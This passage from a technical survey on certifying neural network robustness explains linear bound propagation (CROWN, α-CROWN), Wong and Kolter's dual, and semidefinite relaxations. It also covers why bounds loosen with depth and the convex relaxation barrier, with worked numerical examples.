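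Other multipliers also give valid bounds. For example, adding the top edge twice and −c ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ 1 once each gives x₂ + c ≤ 2, which is looser. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest upper bound. Every set of multipliers allowed in this problem proves a bound, so one can stop the search at any time and keep a valid certificate. Stopping a solver for the original problem early gives no certificate, because the best point found so far, like the result of an attack, gives no upper bound.

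Wong and Kolter showed that the multipliers can also be computed without a solver. A single backward pass through the network, much like the one that computes gradients in training, produces a feasible dual point. The pass starts from the weights of the score and works back to the input. At a stable neuron that is off, it sets the coefficient to zero, and at one that is on, it leaves the coefficient unchanged. At an unstable neuron, it multiplies a positive coefficient by u/(u − l) and a negative one by any number α from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) as well.

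The pass still needs the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. One can get them by treating each hidden neuron as the output, starting with the first layer. To do this, Wong and Kolter's algorithm has to send one vector through the network for each input coordinate and each unstable neuron. They called this the worst-scaling part of their method and considered it infeasible for ImageNet's large photographs.

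### Propagating lines

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, reached the same kind of backward pass without duality. Their method, CROWN, encloses the ReLU of each unstable neuron between two straight lines. The upper one is the top edge of the triangle. The lower one is αz, which lies on or below the ReLU for every α between 0 and 1. An upper bound on the score then takes four steps:

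1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs, and the score never exceeds it.
3. Each of those inputs is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before. Substitute these sums, collect terms, and go back to step 2.
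4. At the input layer, the score is at most a·x + b for some fixed vector a and number b. The formula for linear classifiers gives the maximum of this function over the ball.

In the two-input example, the neuron has weight 1, so step 2 replaces it with (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The score is then at most 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5. This bound is 1 at the centre (0.5, 0.5) and increases by at most 0.5 · (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 within the ball of radius 0.5, which gives 1.5 again.

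The advantage over intervals comes from step 3, where terms that depend on the same input can cancel because the coefficients still refer to particular neurons. For y₁ + y₂ above, the terms in x₂ cancel and the bound is exact.

The method also handles curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, by using tangents and chords in place of the two lines. Zhang and colleagues report that this adds about 20% to the running time. DeepPoly, which another group published in 2019, uses a similar backward pass.

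### Choosing the lower line

The slope α matters only where a neuron enters with a negative weight, or when one wants a lower bound. Suppose the correct answer in the two-input example is yes, so that a certificate needs a lower bound on the score. Let the region be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around (0.6, 0.4). Replacing the neuron by its lower line gives

score ≥ x₂ + α(x₁ − x₂) = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂

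The smallest value of the linear lower bound on the ball is 0.4α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.2 + 0.2α. The neuron's input ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so Wong and Kolter's choice is α = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which gives a bound of 0.35. Choosing α = 1 gives 0.4, the true minimum. With a threshold of 0.38, only the second choice yields a certificate.

CROWN picks α = 1 if u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin, the earlier method of Weng and colleagues, which gives both lines the slope u/(u − l). On a digit network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised the radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is still less than half of one step in pixel brightness. The time per image rose from 9 to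 17 seconds.

Choosing α to minimize the area does not always give the best bound. On the box where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.9, the neuron's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.3, so the rule gives α = 0. The bound is again 0.2 + 0.2α, so this choice gives 0.2, while α = 1 would give the exact value, 0.4. Since the bound depends smoothly on α, a program can find the better value by gradient ascent.

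Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do exactly this for every unstable neuron at once, in a method now known as α-CROWN. Each α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation may stop at any step, just as with the dual. The slopes are in fact dual variables in disguise, a correspondence that Xu and colleagues credit to Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. For given limits l and u, the best slopes reach the same bound as the linear program with triangles. (Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 processor-years solving such programs exactly and found that it hardly narrowed the gap to the attacks.)

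α-CROWN can even do better than a linear program that takes its limits from a cheaper method. The program treats l and u as given numbers. The slopes also affect the bounds on the hidden neurons, so tuning them there narrows l and u and shrinks the triangles.

### Time and memory

Suppose every layer has n neurons, and consider the cost of bounding one neuron in layer k.

| Method | Work | Memory | Bound in the two-input example |
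|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | About 2n multiplications | Two numbers | 2 |
| CROWN | About kn² multiplications per limit | n coefficients during the backward pass | 1.5 |
| α-CROWN | A few times kn² for every gradient step | Also a slope for each unstable neuron in earlier layers | 1.5 |
| Triangles with a solver | Two linear programs with about kn neurons each | Up to kn² weights as constraints | 1.5 |

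For n = 1,000 and k = 5, intervals take about 2,000 multiplications and one CROWN pass takes about 5 million. Over a network with m layers, the CROWN total grows as m²n³, since every hidden neuron needs its own pass. This is far more computation than running the network, but it consists of matrix products, which computers do quickly. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. On small networks, solving a linear program for every neuron was slower by orders of magnitude. Linear-programming solvers also gain little from graphics processors, which Xu and colleagues cite as a main reason for replacing them. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett report in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that linear bound propagation with tuned slopes remains the basis of the leading verifiers.

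Memory has since become a limit too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs. The layer's weights take up 4 GB, and memory use peaked at about 27 GB on a batch of 2,048 inputs. When α-CROWN ran inside a search, its slopes took more memory than the weights. Each hidden neuron has its own backward pass and so its own best slopes, as many as 10 million per example for five layers of 1,000 neurons.

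### Why looseness grows with depth

The interval for each neuron in the first layer is exact, because some input drives the neuron to each extreme. But different neurons can reach their extremes at different inputs. For example, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) reaches its maximum of 2 only at (1, 1), and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) reaches its maximum of 2 only at (1, −1). Their sum never exceeds 2, but adding the two interval maxima gives a bound of 4. The top edges of the triangles add up to x₁ + 2, so the triangle bound is 3.

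The mismatch grows with the width of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1, where every weight is +1 or −1 at random and the score is the sum of the outputs. Each neuron's output can reach d, so intervals give a bound of md. The triangles allow at least md/2, because when all inputs are 0, every neuron's true output is 0 but the top edge of its triangle permits d/2, for all of them at once. The true maximum grows more slowly, at most in proportion to m√d + d√m, by a semidefinite bound that considers the neurons jointly.

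With 100 neurons and 100 inputs, the interval bound is 10,000 and the triangle bound is about 5,400. For a typical draw of weights, no input produces a value above about 1,400. If the numbers of neurons and inputs both double, the interval and triangle bounds grow about fourfold, while the limit on the true maximum grows by a factor of 2.8.

This factor compounds with depth. If another layer of 100 neurons with random ±1 weights follows, the interval radius grows by a factor of about 50, because the ReLU halves each radius and each new neuron adds up 100 of them. A third layer multiplies it by about 50 again. By contrast, such a random 100 × 100 matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of only about 20, and a ReLU does not stretch it at all. More generally, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the growth over k similar layers as ρ^k, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W|.

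The error of the triangle relaxation also compounds with depth, as stacking the two-input example shows. The maximum of four inputs is max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), where a = max(x₁, x₂) and b = max(x₃, x₄). The true maximum is still 1. The triangle bound puts a and b between 0 and 1.5, so a − b ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, and the new score is at most (a + b + 1.5)/2 = 2.25. With eight inputs the bound is 3.375. Each level multiplies the triangle bound by 1.5, because the error at one level widens the triangle at the next. The interval bound doubles at each level. After ten levels, with 1,024 inputs, the score still cannot exceed 1, but the triangle bound is about 58 and the interval bound is 1,024.

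Wong and Kolter compared interval bounds with the true output range on a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. Its weights typically had size 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, which is closer to practice than ±1. For ε = 0.05, the first output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, but interval bounds put it between −11.68 and 13.47, a range over 600 times too wide. The interval radii are about 0.056 in the first layer, and each later layer multiplies them by about 4, since the 100 weights have an average absolute value of 0.08 and the ReLUs remove about half the total radius. This rough calculation gives a radius of about 14 after four such layers, compared with the measured 12.6. The triangle relaxation, with limits from the backward pass, stayed close to the true range.

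Using intervals for even part of a network can make CROWN's bounds much looser. To split CROWN across two graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the hidden neurons. With two layers there were no such neurons, and the bounds agreed with ordinary CROWN's to about seven decimal places. With four layers they were off by 2.5 to 5.6, and with six layers by more than 750.

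The backward pass is exact for a network of any size as long as every neuron is stable and the limits are tight enough to show it. Once the radius ε is large enough to make some neurons unstable, increasing it further raises the maximum error at each of them and makes more neurons unstable. For example, consider a neuron whose input range has centre 0.5 and radius r, which grows with ε. The triangle adds no error up to r = 0.5. The largest error is 0.375 at r = 1 and 0.94 at r = 2, so doubling the radius multiplies the error by 2.5. Loose limits have the same effect as a larger ε, because they can make a stable neuron look unstable. If a neuron's true range is 0.1 to 0.5 but the computed range is −0.3 to 0.9, the triangle adds an error of up to 0.225, whereas the true range would add none.

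In Wong and Kolter's random networks, the triangle relaxation was very close to the exact answer at ε = 0.05 and much looser at ε = 0.25. For an ordinary digit classifier, the largest radius they could certify was around 0.007 for typical correctly classified images. At ε = 0.1, an attack fooled that classifier on 81.68% of the images, and they could not certify any image with their bound.

The triangle relaxation can also fail to certify networks that resist attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 digits at ε = 0.1. On a 500-neuron network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, it failed to certify 22% of the images, and the attack succeeded on 18%. On a network of the same size trained with a different bound, it failed to certify 97%, although the attack succeeded on only 15%. For a typical image, about 20% of the hidden neurons were unstable in the first network and 75% in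 the second. A third network had three hidden layers and was trained on attacked images. The attack succeeded on 9% of the digits, but the triangle relaxation, with interval limits for the hidden neurons, certified none of the 1,000.

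## The first semidefinite certificates, 2018 to 2020

The triangle relaxation bounds each neuron alone, so it lets many neurons reach their worst values together even when no input produces that combination. In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published two relaxations that restrict the neurons jointly. Both are semidefinite programs (SDPs), which maximise a weighted sum of the entries of a symmetric matrix under linear constraints, where the matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can handle SDPs in polynomial time, though more slowly than comparable linear programs.

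The matrix represents a square table of all the products yᵢyⱼ of numbers y₁, …, yₙ. Any quadratic expression in these numbers is a weighted sum of the table's entries. The table has no negative eigenvalues and has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition makes the problem hard, and dropping it leaves an SDP. The SDP's feasible matrices include every such table and many others, so its optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

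### The steepest slope of a binary classifier

"Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples" (Raghunathan and colleagues, January 2018) derives a certificate in four steps for a classifier with two classes and one hidden layer.

The first step extends the formula for linear classifiers, where the worst margin is the margin at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In a network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, and it changes from point to point. A straight path leads from the centre to any input in the ball, and the margin changes by the slope accumulated along that path. Therefore

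margin anywhere in the ball ≤ margin at the centre + ε · G

where G is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries at any point of the ball. The gradient at the centre alone would not give a bound. Some failed defences had made the margin flat at the training examples and sharply curved right next to them.

The second step removes the input from the problem. Let vᵢ be the weight of hidden neuron i in the margin, and Wᵢⱼ the weight of input j in that neuron. The gradient entry for input j is the sum of sᵢvᵢWᵢⱼ over all hidden neurons, where sᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. Working out which on/off patterns occur in the ball is hard, so the method allows all of them and lets each sᵢ take any value from 0 to 1.

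The third step gets rid of the absolute values. For any number g, |g| is the largest value of t·g with t between −1 and 1. With one such t for each input,

G ≤ maximum of Σ tⱼWᵢⱼvᵢsᵢ, summed over all i and j.

This problem contains products of unknowns and closely resembles MAXCUT, a classic NP-hard problem. The goal in MAXCUT is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. If each node is labeled +1 or −1 according to its group, an edge runs between the groups when the product of its two nodes' labels is −1.

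The fourth step is the relaxation that Goemans and Williamson applied to MAXCUT in 1995. The substitution sᵢ = (1 + rᵢ)/2 gives variables rᵢ that run from −1 to 1. With the number 1, all the t's and all the r's in one list, the objective is a weighted sum of products of two list items. The SDP replaces the table of these products with any matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1.

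In the two-input example, the score is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and its gradient is (s, 1 − s). The absolute entries add up to 1 for every s from 0 to 1. The score at the centre of the square is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5, so the first three steps give the bound 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 1, which is exact. The quadratic problem is to maximise

t₁s + t₂(1 − s) = ½(t₁ + t₂ + t₁r − t₂r)

and its true maximum is 1. The SDP's maximum is √2, so the bound on the score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 · √2, or about 1.207. That beats the triangle's 1.5 but still lies above the threshold of 1.1.

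An eigenvalue calculation confirms the √2. Let N be the symmetric matrix of weights that the objective puts on the products, and let λ be its largest eigenvalue. For any matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the objective is at most λ times the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. Here λ = √2/4 and the four diagonal entries add up to at most 4, so the objective is at most √2. For a general network, one can subtract any numbers h₁, …, hₙ from the diagonal of N before finding λ, then add the positive ones to the bound. Every choice of h gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the same bound as the SDP. Finding an eigenvalue is fast enough to do at every training step, so Raghunathan and colleagues could train a network to have a low bound.

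The SDP depends only on the network's weights, so its solution can be reused for every image. A digit classifier has 45 pairs of classes, and solving the SDP took about ten minutes per pair, or roughly eight hours for the whole network. Certifying an image then requires one run of the network and a comparison of the resulting margins with ε times the stored slope bounds.

Their trained network has 500 hidden neurons and misclassifies 4.2% of unaltered MNIST digits. The certificates prove that no attack with ε = 0.1 can raise the error rate above 35%. A strong gradient attack raised it to 16%, so the true worst-case error rate is between 16% and 35%, which is a rather wide range.

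The SDP bound was much worse on other networks. Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same size that they had trained with their linear-programming bound. Their method proved that this network's error was at most 26%, while the SDP gave a bound of 93%. On the network trained for the SDP, the SDP gave a bound of 35% and the linear program gave 99%. The attack fooled neither network on more than 22% of the images, so the 93% and 99% bounds were high because the relaxations were loose.

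### How much each step can lose

Each product in the quadratic problem pairs a t with an r or with the constant 1, never two t's or two r's. Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that for problems of this form, the SDP's optimum is at most a fixed multiple of the true maximum, whatever the weights and the number of variables. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) showed that this guarantee covers the certificate of January 2018, which its inventors had treated as a heuristic.

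Nobody knows the exact value of the factor. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026) narrowed it to between 1.7135 and 1.7818 in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, with proofs they found together with an AI research system. In the two-input example, the optimal value of the SDP is √2 (about 1.414) times that of the quadratic problem.

Proofs of such guarantees turn the matrix back into ordinary numbers. The simplest case is Nesterov's π/2 theorem of 1998, for quadratic expressions that are never negative. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, give a short proof:

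1. Treat the entries of the optimal matrix as correlations between normally distributed random variables. Draw one sample and keep only the signs.
2. If two variables have correlation ρ, the product of their signs is (2/π) · arcsin ρ on average.
3. The power series of the arcsine has only positive coefficients. It follows that the objective, evaluated at the random signs, is on average at least 2/π of the SDP's optimum.
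4. Some choice of signs does at least as well as the average, so the SDP overshoots the true maximum by a factor of at most π/2, or about 1.571.

Wang and colleagues use this theorem for ℓ2 balls, where the quadratic expression is the square of the slope. The bound on the slope is therefore too high by a factor of at most √(π/2), about 1.253. The factor for MAXCUT is about 1.14. If a quadratic problem has neither the two-sided form nor a sign restriction, the gap can grow like the logarithm of the number of variables.

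In practice the loss can be much smaller than the guarantee allows. For a digit network with 16 hidden neurons, Wang and colleagues checked every on/off pattern and found the exact answer to the quadratic problem, 175.24. The SDP gave 185.18, 6% more. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, a much cruder method, gave 578.54. With 256 neurons there were too many patterns to check, so they compared the SDP's bound of 425.04 with the steepest slope among 200,000 random inputs, 306.98.

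Grothendieck's factor applies only to the fourth step. The second step can loosen the bound by any amount, because it treats every on/off pattern as possible. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the score is 10 times the first minus 10 times the second. The score is 0 for every input, but the method allows the first neuron to be on while the second is off, which gives a slope of 10 and a possible change of 10ε. The method also ignores the example's position and the constants added to each neuron's input, although these determine which neurons can switch.

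### A ReLU as a quadratic equation

The second SDP, published later in 2018, applies to networks of any depth and uses the actual input region. Raghunathan and colleagues start from an exact description of a neuron with input z and output c:

c(c − z) = 0
c ≥ z
c ≥ 0

The equation requires c to be either 0 or z, and the two inequalities ensure that it is the larger. The input region can also be described by quadratic constraints. A number x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which is the same as x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

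All these constraints are linear in the variables and their products. The SDP lists the number 1, every input and every neuron's output, replaces the table of their products with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, and drops the requirement that the matrix have rank one. In the two-input example, the list is 1, x₁, x₂, c, and the matrix has ten distinct entries. The constraint c² = c(x₁ − x₂) requires one entry to equal the difference of two others.

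In a deeper network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A digit network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons needs a matrix with 1,135 rows and almost 645,000 distinct entries. The constraint x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu also applies to the hidden neurons, with limits l and u from interval arithmetic. Without these hidden-layer constraints, the SDP left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

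### Numbers as vectors

A matrix without negative eigenvalues is a table of dot products between vectors. Each number in the list therefore corresponds to a vector. Let X be the vector for x, and let E be the vector for the constant 1, which has length 1. The value of x is the dot product X·E, which measures how far X extends in the direction of E, and the entry for x² is the squared length |X|². If all the vectors lie on the line through E, the matrix has rank one and describes an actual input. The relaxation also allows vectors that don't lie on this line.

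The constraint c(c − z) = 0 now says that C is perpendicular to C − Z. By the theorem about angles in a semicircle, the tip of C lies on the sphere that has Z as a diameter. The sphere has its centre at Z/2 and radius |Z|/2, so the furthest it reaches in the direction of E is

c ≤ (z + |Z|)/2

An ordinary ReLU outputs max(z, 0) = (z + |z|)/2. The relaxation treats z as the component of a vector Z along a fixed direction and replaces |z| with the length of Z, which is larger whenever Z is not parallel to that direction.

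In the two-input example, x₂ goes straight into the score, so only the difference a = x₁ − x₂ passes through a ReLU. Each input lies between 0 and 1, which gives |X|² ≤ x. A vector with value v can therefore reach at most √(v − v²) sideways. Suppose that both inputs have the value v, and that their vectors tilt as far as possible in opposite directions. The difference vector A then has the value 0 but the length 2√(v − v²), so the neuron can output √(v − v²) where a real neuron outputs 0. The score is

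v + √(v − v²)

The score is 1 at v = 0.5. It is also 1 at v = 1, because the vectors cannot tilt there. Between these points it peaks at (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, when v ≈ 0.854 and the neuron outputs 0.354. The first SDP gave the same value.

A short calculation shows that no other matrix does better. Let p = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and q = 2c − a. The score x₂ + c equals (1 + p + q)/2. Because c² = ca, the square of q is a², and so

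p² + q² = 2(x₁² − x₁) + 2(x₂² − x₂) + 1 ≤ 1

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2, and the same holds for the values of two vectors. The score is therefore at most (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207. The inequality uses only the sum of the two input constraints, x₁² + x₂² ≤ x₁ + x₂, which describes the disc through the four corners of the square. The true maximum of the score over that disc is also 1.207. Adding the top edge of the triangle to the SDP does not help, because the neuron's output at the SDP's optimum is 0.354 and the edge allows up to 0.5 there.

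### When the gap is small

The error at a neuron is (|Z| − |z|)/2, so it is small when the vector has little room to tilt. For an input with range l to u, the tip of the vector must lie in a ball of radius (u − l)/2. The error is therefore smaller when the range is narrow or the value is near either end of it.

For a single neuron on its own, the triangle is at least as tight as the SDP. If the neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, then at z = 0 the output can be as high as 0.87 under the SDP and 0.75 under the triangle. The two bounds agree when the range is symmetric around zero.

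The SDP is better when several terms depend on the same inputs. Take again ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, where the true maximum is 2 and the triangle bound is 3. The vectors satisfy

|X₁ + X₂|² + |X₁ − X₂|² = 2|X₁|² + 2|X₂|² ≤ 4

so one neuron's input vector can only get very long if the other's gets shorter. The SDP bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

This shared limit matters much more with many neurons. In the random layer from before, with m neurons and d inputs, the score is the sum of all the outputs. Let T be the sum of |C|² over all neurons. Each neuron satisfies |C|² = C·Z, and each Z is a weighted sum of the input vectors, whose lengths are at most 1. Adding over the neurons gives T ≤ ‖W‖ · √T · √d, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any vector, so √T ≤ ‖W‖√d. With m outputs, the score is at most √m · √T, which is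 at most √(md) · ‖W‖.

When the entries of W are random signs, ‖W‖ is about √m + √d, so the SDP's bound is at most about m√d + d√m, while the triangle bound grows as md. With 100 neurons and 100 inputs, the SDP's bound is at most about 2,000, and the triangle bound is about 5,400.

However, the SDP's bound can exceed the true maximum score by an arbitrarily large factor. For the pair of identical neurons with weights 10 and −10, the true score is always 0, but the SDP gives a bound of 5ε around x = 0. This is half of the first SDP's bound, but its ratio to the true maximum is still infinite. Froese and colleagues' hardness result rules out a constant-factor guarantee for any polynomial-time method unless P = NP.

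Cutting the input region into pieces and bounding each one also narrows the ranges. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* that this tightens both the triangle relaxation and the SDP. They measured how far the SDP's solution is from rank one and showed that, for cuts along a given direction, equal spacing is best by this measure.

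In the two-input example, cutting the square into four equal squares lowers the SDP bound from 1.207 to 1.104, slightly above the threshold of 1.1. Cutting it into nine lowers the bound to 1.069, which is enough for a certificate. A single cut along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ would be better, because the neuron is stable on each side and the bound is exact. Anderson and colleagues proved that, in general, choosing the two-piece cut with the smallest error for the triangle relaxation is NP-hard.

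### Three networks trained by other methods

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the second SDP on the same 1,000 digits and three networks as the triangle relaxation, again at ε = 0.1. None of the networks had been designed for the second SDP. The table gives the share of digits the attack flipped and the share each method failed to certify.

| Network | Attack succeeds | Second SDP | Triangle relaxation | First SDP |
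|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hidden neurons, trained with the first SDP | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| 500 hidden neurons, trained with Wong and Kolter's bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, trained on attacked images | 9% | 18% | 100% | Does not apply |

The second SDP gave the best bound on every network. For the first two, it was slightly better than the bounds they had been trained to minimise. On the first network, where most hidden neurons switch, the SDP left 5% of the images undecided. On the second, where few do, the triangle relaxation was nearly as good.

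The third network was trained without any bound. The SDP reduced its share of uncertified images from 100% to 18%, while the attack succeeded on 9%. Some of the remaining 9% may be vulnerable to a stronger attack, because the right class led by an average of only 1.2 on these images after the attack, compared with 4.5 on the images that the SDP certified.

The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, five times as long as the linear program. Exact solvers did no better on the first network. With up to 20 minutes per image, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues could not prove an error bound below about 30%. Size was a bigger problem for the SDP, because the solvers available in 2018 could not handle it for large convolutional networks. Researchers later spent years developing faster ones.

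### Exact for one layer, loose for two

SDP relaxations often give the exact answer in other fields, such as integer programming and matrix completion. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, asked when this happens for ReLU networks. Zhang fixes a target output and a tolerance ρ, then looks for the smallest change to the input that brings the network's output within ρ of the target, rather than the worst margin in a ball. The usual problem, where the score only has to cross a threshold, is the limit as ρ goes to infinity.

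Zhang worked out when the SDP is exact for a single neuron. Suppose the input is −1 and the target output is 1. With a tolerance of 0.3, the neuron must output at least 0.7, so the input has to move by 1.7, and the SDP gives 1.7. With a tolerance of 0.8, the true distance is 1.2, but the SDP gives about 1.04. The SDP is exact here for tolerances below 0.5, loose from 0.5 up to 1, and exact again from 1 onwards, where the input need not move.

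Zhang proved that the SDP is exact for a whole hidden layer if, apart from the trivial case where no change is needed, every neuron's target output is positive, the tolerance is small compared with those outputs, and the starting point is not too far from the target. The formula for these conditions also requires that the layer has no more neurons than inputs. Zhang calls the assumptions mild, but they imply that every neuron is on at the solution. They also concern the modified problem, not the usual question about a threshold. For that question, the SDP has a gap of 0.207 in the two-input example with a single neuron.

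Zhang experimented with 1,000 pairs of digit images, looking for the smallest change to one image that would bring a layer's output close to its output for the other image. The SDP's success rate reached 100% with the first layer of a convolutional network but was 0% with two or more layers.

Even a redundant second layer can cause a gap between the SDP bound and the true distance. Applying a ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, so for the input −1, the target 1 and a tolerance of 0.3, the true distance is still 1.7, but the two-layer SDP gives about 1.61. With one layer, the tolerance keeps the output vector C inside a ball around E, and the shortest vector in that ball lies along E. With two layers, the ball constrains only the second output, so the first output vector C can tilt away from E. Tilting lowers its value c, but the second neuron can still output up to (c +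 |C|)/2. The SDP solution is therefore closer to the starting point than any real input that meets the target within the tolerance.

Later exactness results also have narrow conditions. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which DeepSDP, a related certificate from 2019, is exact on the actual verification problem for single-layer networks. When the input region is a box, the weight matrix must be diagonal, so each neuron may depend on only one input. The result therefore does not cover the two-input example, where the neuron depends on both inputs.

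## Proofs that convex relaxations have a ceiling, 2019 to 2026

By 2019 there were at least half a dozen fast linear methods, some based on propagating lines and others on duality, and each new one gave slightly better bounds than the last. To find out how far this could go, Salman and colleagues showed that all of these methods approximate a single linear program, then solved that program exactly on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

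### One limit for a whole family

The convex program uses a triangle relaxation for every unstable ReLU. The lower and upper limits on each neuron's input come from solving smaller programs of the same kind to optimality. No convex relaxation that relates each ReLU's output only to its own input can give a tighter bound. Fast-Lin, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's backward pass avoid the solver but usually give looser bounds.

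Salman and colleagues proved that relaxing the ReLUs first gives the same bound as attaching multipliers directly to the exact equations c = max(z, 0) and searching for the multipliers that give the lowest bound. With the multipliers fixed, the second method's problem splits into one small maximisation per neuron, of a linear function over the graph of the ReLU. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, and the hull of a ReLU's graph is the triangle used in the relaxation.

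The experiment measured how much precision was lost by the methods that need less computation. The table shows three digit-classification networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack gives a lower bound on the true failure rate, and the exact solver gives an upper bound. The last two columns give the share of images that each relaxation could not certify.

| How the network was trained | ε | Attack succeeds | Exact solver, one hour per image | Best triangle program | Wong and Kolter's backward pass |
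|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacked images, solving every program to optimality lowered the bound from 71% to 62%. The exact solver had shown that the true rate was at most 34%, so the new bound was still at least 27 points too high. Salman and colleagues also compared radii on ten images per network. On digit networks that had not been trained for certification, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the triangle program could certify.

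They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It matters most for networks that someone else has trained. In the last row, where the training favoured a tight bound, the gap is only about three points.

### Bounding neurons together

When x₁ and x₂ are both between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 2, but the triangle relaxation of each ReLU allows the sum to reach 3.

Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Each ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangles accept any point (a, b) in a square with sides of length 4. Only the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2 really occurs. In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, proposed a method called k-ReLU that uses such shapes. For k = 2 it works as follows:

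1. Bound a, b, a + b and a − b from above and below, which gives the diamond.
2. Cut the diamond into four parts by the signs of a and b. Both ReLUs are linear on each part.
3. Compute the smallest convex set that contains all four parts together with their outputs.

The result includes a new inequality, 2·ReLU(a) + 2·ReLU(b) ≤ a + b + 2. Since a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2, the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 2, which is its exact maximum. Singh and colleagues used the same pair of neurons to verify that ReLU(a) + 2·ReLU(b) ≤ 4. The joint inequality gives this bound, while the triangle relaxation gives 5.

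A group of k neurons has 2^k sign patterns and needs a convex hull in 2k dimensions, so the computation grows steeply with k. Singh and colleagues computed the hull directly only for groups of two or three. On a digit network with nine layers of 200 neurons, they measured the volume of the box that contains the ten outputs. It fell from 4.5 · 10¹⁴ with triangles to 5.1 · 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 · 10⁵ with triples. The volume exaggerates the improvement because the box has ten dimensions. On average, each side became about 5 times shorter with pairs and 8 times shorter with triples.

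Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a way past the barrier that still handles one neuron at a time. The triangle relates a neuron's output to its weighted sum z. They related the output to all the separate inputs that go into z, and described the convex hull exactly when those inputs lie in a box. In the two-input example, the hull adds two upper limits on the neuron's output c:

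c ≤ x₁
c ≤ 1 − x₂

The first limit, c ≤ x₁, holds because x₂ is never negative, and the second, c ≤ 1 − x₂, holds because x₁ is at most 1. The top edge of the triangle, c ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, is the average of the two. At the corner (1, 1), the triangle allows an output of 0.5, but the two limits allow only 0. The second limit gives x₂ + c ≤ 1, which is the exact worst case, so this relaxation certifies the classifier with threshold 1.1.

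For a neuron with d inputs, the number of inequalities can grow exponentially with d, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes time proportional to d. A program can therefore add inequalities only as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. One adds the inequalities to the linear program in three rounds, and the other uses a single well-chosen inequality per neuron in a CROWN-style backward pass.

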